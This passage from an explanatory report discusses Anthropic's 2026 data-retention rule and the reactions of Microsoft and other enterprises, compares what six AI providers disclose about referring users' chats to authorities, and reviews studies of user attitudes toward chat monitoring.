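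Free Press Journal reported that the restriction applied only to the menu of models in Microsoft's internal versions of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and that staff could still use other Claude models there under zero data retention. This was narrower than some headlines suggested. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* describes the ban as temporary.

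Microsoft is the best-documented case. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms were unable to adopt the models, but does not name any. She attributes this to privacy frameworks and the GDPR. The GDPR does not ban 30 days of storage outright, so her explanation oversimplifies the law, but a cautious legal department could reasonably have refused to risk a violation with its clients' data.

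Some large customers supported the rule. Anthropic's page about the policy included endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe, but Anthropic chose which customers to quote. Databricks later became an early tester of OpenAI's alternative. A company can want misuse monitoring and still prefer that the provider not keep the text.

#### The forecast in Anthropic's risk report

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic called the rule "a decision we believe will be unpopular with customers" who expected zero retention. It added that the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. Anthropic worded this as a forecast, but it published the report two months after Microsoft's restriction.

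The prediction about competitors came true within about a week, when OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) called the announcement a competitive wedge and quoted the security chief of Abridge, a healthcare AI company, who praised OpenAI for listening to its customers.

On September 1, Anthropic announced customer-held storage and a temporary exemption for eligible businesses. The retention rule still applied to subscribers without an enterprise plan. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, citing CNBC, notes that Anthropic earned most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to go public.

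A law firm may believe every promise Anthropic makes and still be unable to let another company store its clients' documents, so I would not call all of this a loss of trust. The news coverage also doesn't report how many customers refused the models in June or returned in September, so the reversal shows that the objections mattered to Anthropic but not how much business it lost.

### What providers tell users about referrals

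In October 2026, Cheon and colleagues compared what six American providers disclose by reading 27 of their public documents. The three evaluators, all members of the research team, were unanimous on 41 of 48 judgments. The table summarizes their findings on when a company may give a user's chats to the authorities or other outsiders without being asked.

| Company | Stated grounds for disclosure | Does it say that a person decides? | What it explains about the process |
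|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others; its privacy policy has broader grounds | Yes | Detection, human review, investigation and referral |
| Meta | Emergencies, fraud, protection of rights and property, and others | No; review may be automated or human | How detection and assessment can lead to contact with police |
| Microsoft | Emergencies; crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | No | The situations only |
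| Anthropic | Serious harm to a person or to property | No | The situations only |
| xAI | Protection of rights, property and personal safety | No | The purpose only |
| Google | Protection of rights, property and safety | No | The purpose only |

OpenAI has faced the most criticism over referrals and explains the most about them. But its safety notice limits referrals to planned violence, while its later privacy policy allows it to share data with governments for other reasons, such as protecting property. Cheon and colleagues found that no company explained which of its documents takes priority when they conflict. None disclosed the specific facts that decide a case, or whether it tells users after reporting them.

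These findings are about documents, so a company with vague rules may still be careful in practice. For example, human reviewers reportedly checked the messages in the Florida case before Anthropic contacted the police, although Anthropic does not promise this in its policies.

Cheon and colleagues argue that companies should publish the factors that decide whether they refer a user to the police, such as a target, a weapon or signs of preparation, but not how their software detects them. This is their answer to the objection that fuller disclosure would help offenders avoid detection. A careful offender could still leave those details out, but someone who writes to a chatbot in anger would have a better idea of what might get them reported.

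### Disclosure or design?

Tran and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment. They showed each of 300 participants 30 short scenarios in which somebody received a user's ChatGPT conversations, and randomly varied seven details, including the recipient, the purpose and whether the user knew. Participants rated how appropriate each use was, again from 0 to 100.

When the user had consented in advance and the data contained no identifying details, the score was about 41. Not telling users about the collection lowered it by 4.2 points. Telling them without asking for consent made no detectable difference. Failing to anonymise the chats lowered the score by 1.4 points, and leaving in personal details lowered it by 2.0. The recipient and purpose had no detectable effect, even when the recipient was a government agency or the purpose was fighting terrorism.

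Secrecy lowered the average score more than the absence of either safeguard did, but the average stayed below the neutral score of 50 under every combination of disclosure and safeguards. The scenarios were about sharing chats with others, and none compared storing every chat with storing only flagged ones. The results are therefore better evidence that users dislike hidden monitoring than that they prefer one design over the other.

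Disclosure can also make people more guarded. Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, carried a notice that human reviewers processed conversations. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025), a study of users' posts, describes one user who cited the notice when warning others not to enter private information, which is the kind of caution the notice should encourage. Some users complained that ChatGPT lacked a similar warning.

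For businesses, the design mattered more. In June, Anthropic had told them how long it would keep their text, who could read it and how it would log each access, but this did not satisfy many regulated firms. They objected mainly to the storage itself, so Anthropic changed where the text was held. Consumers have not been offered that choice, and better security might not persuade all non-users. F-Secure (2026) surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and Britain and found that 51.4 percent of non-users would avoid chatbots even with a strong security guarantee.

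The two designs would be fairly simple to test directly. Researchers could tell one randomly chosen group of users that a service keeps every chat for 30 days, and another that it keeps only flagged chats, with the same rules for human review for both groups. They could then compare how many sensitive questions each group asked.
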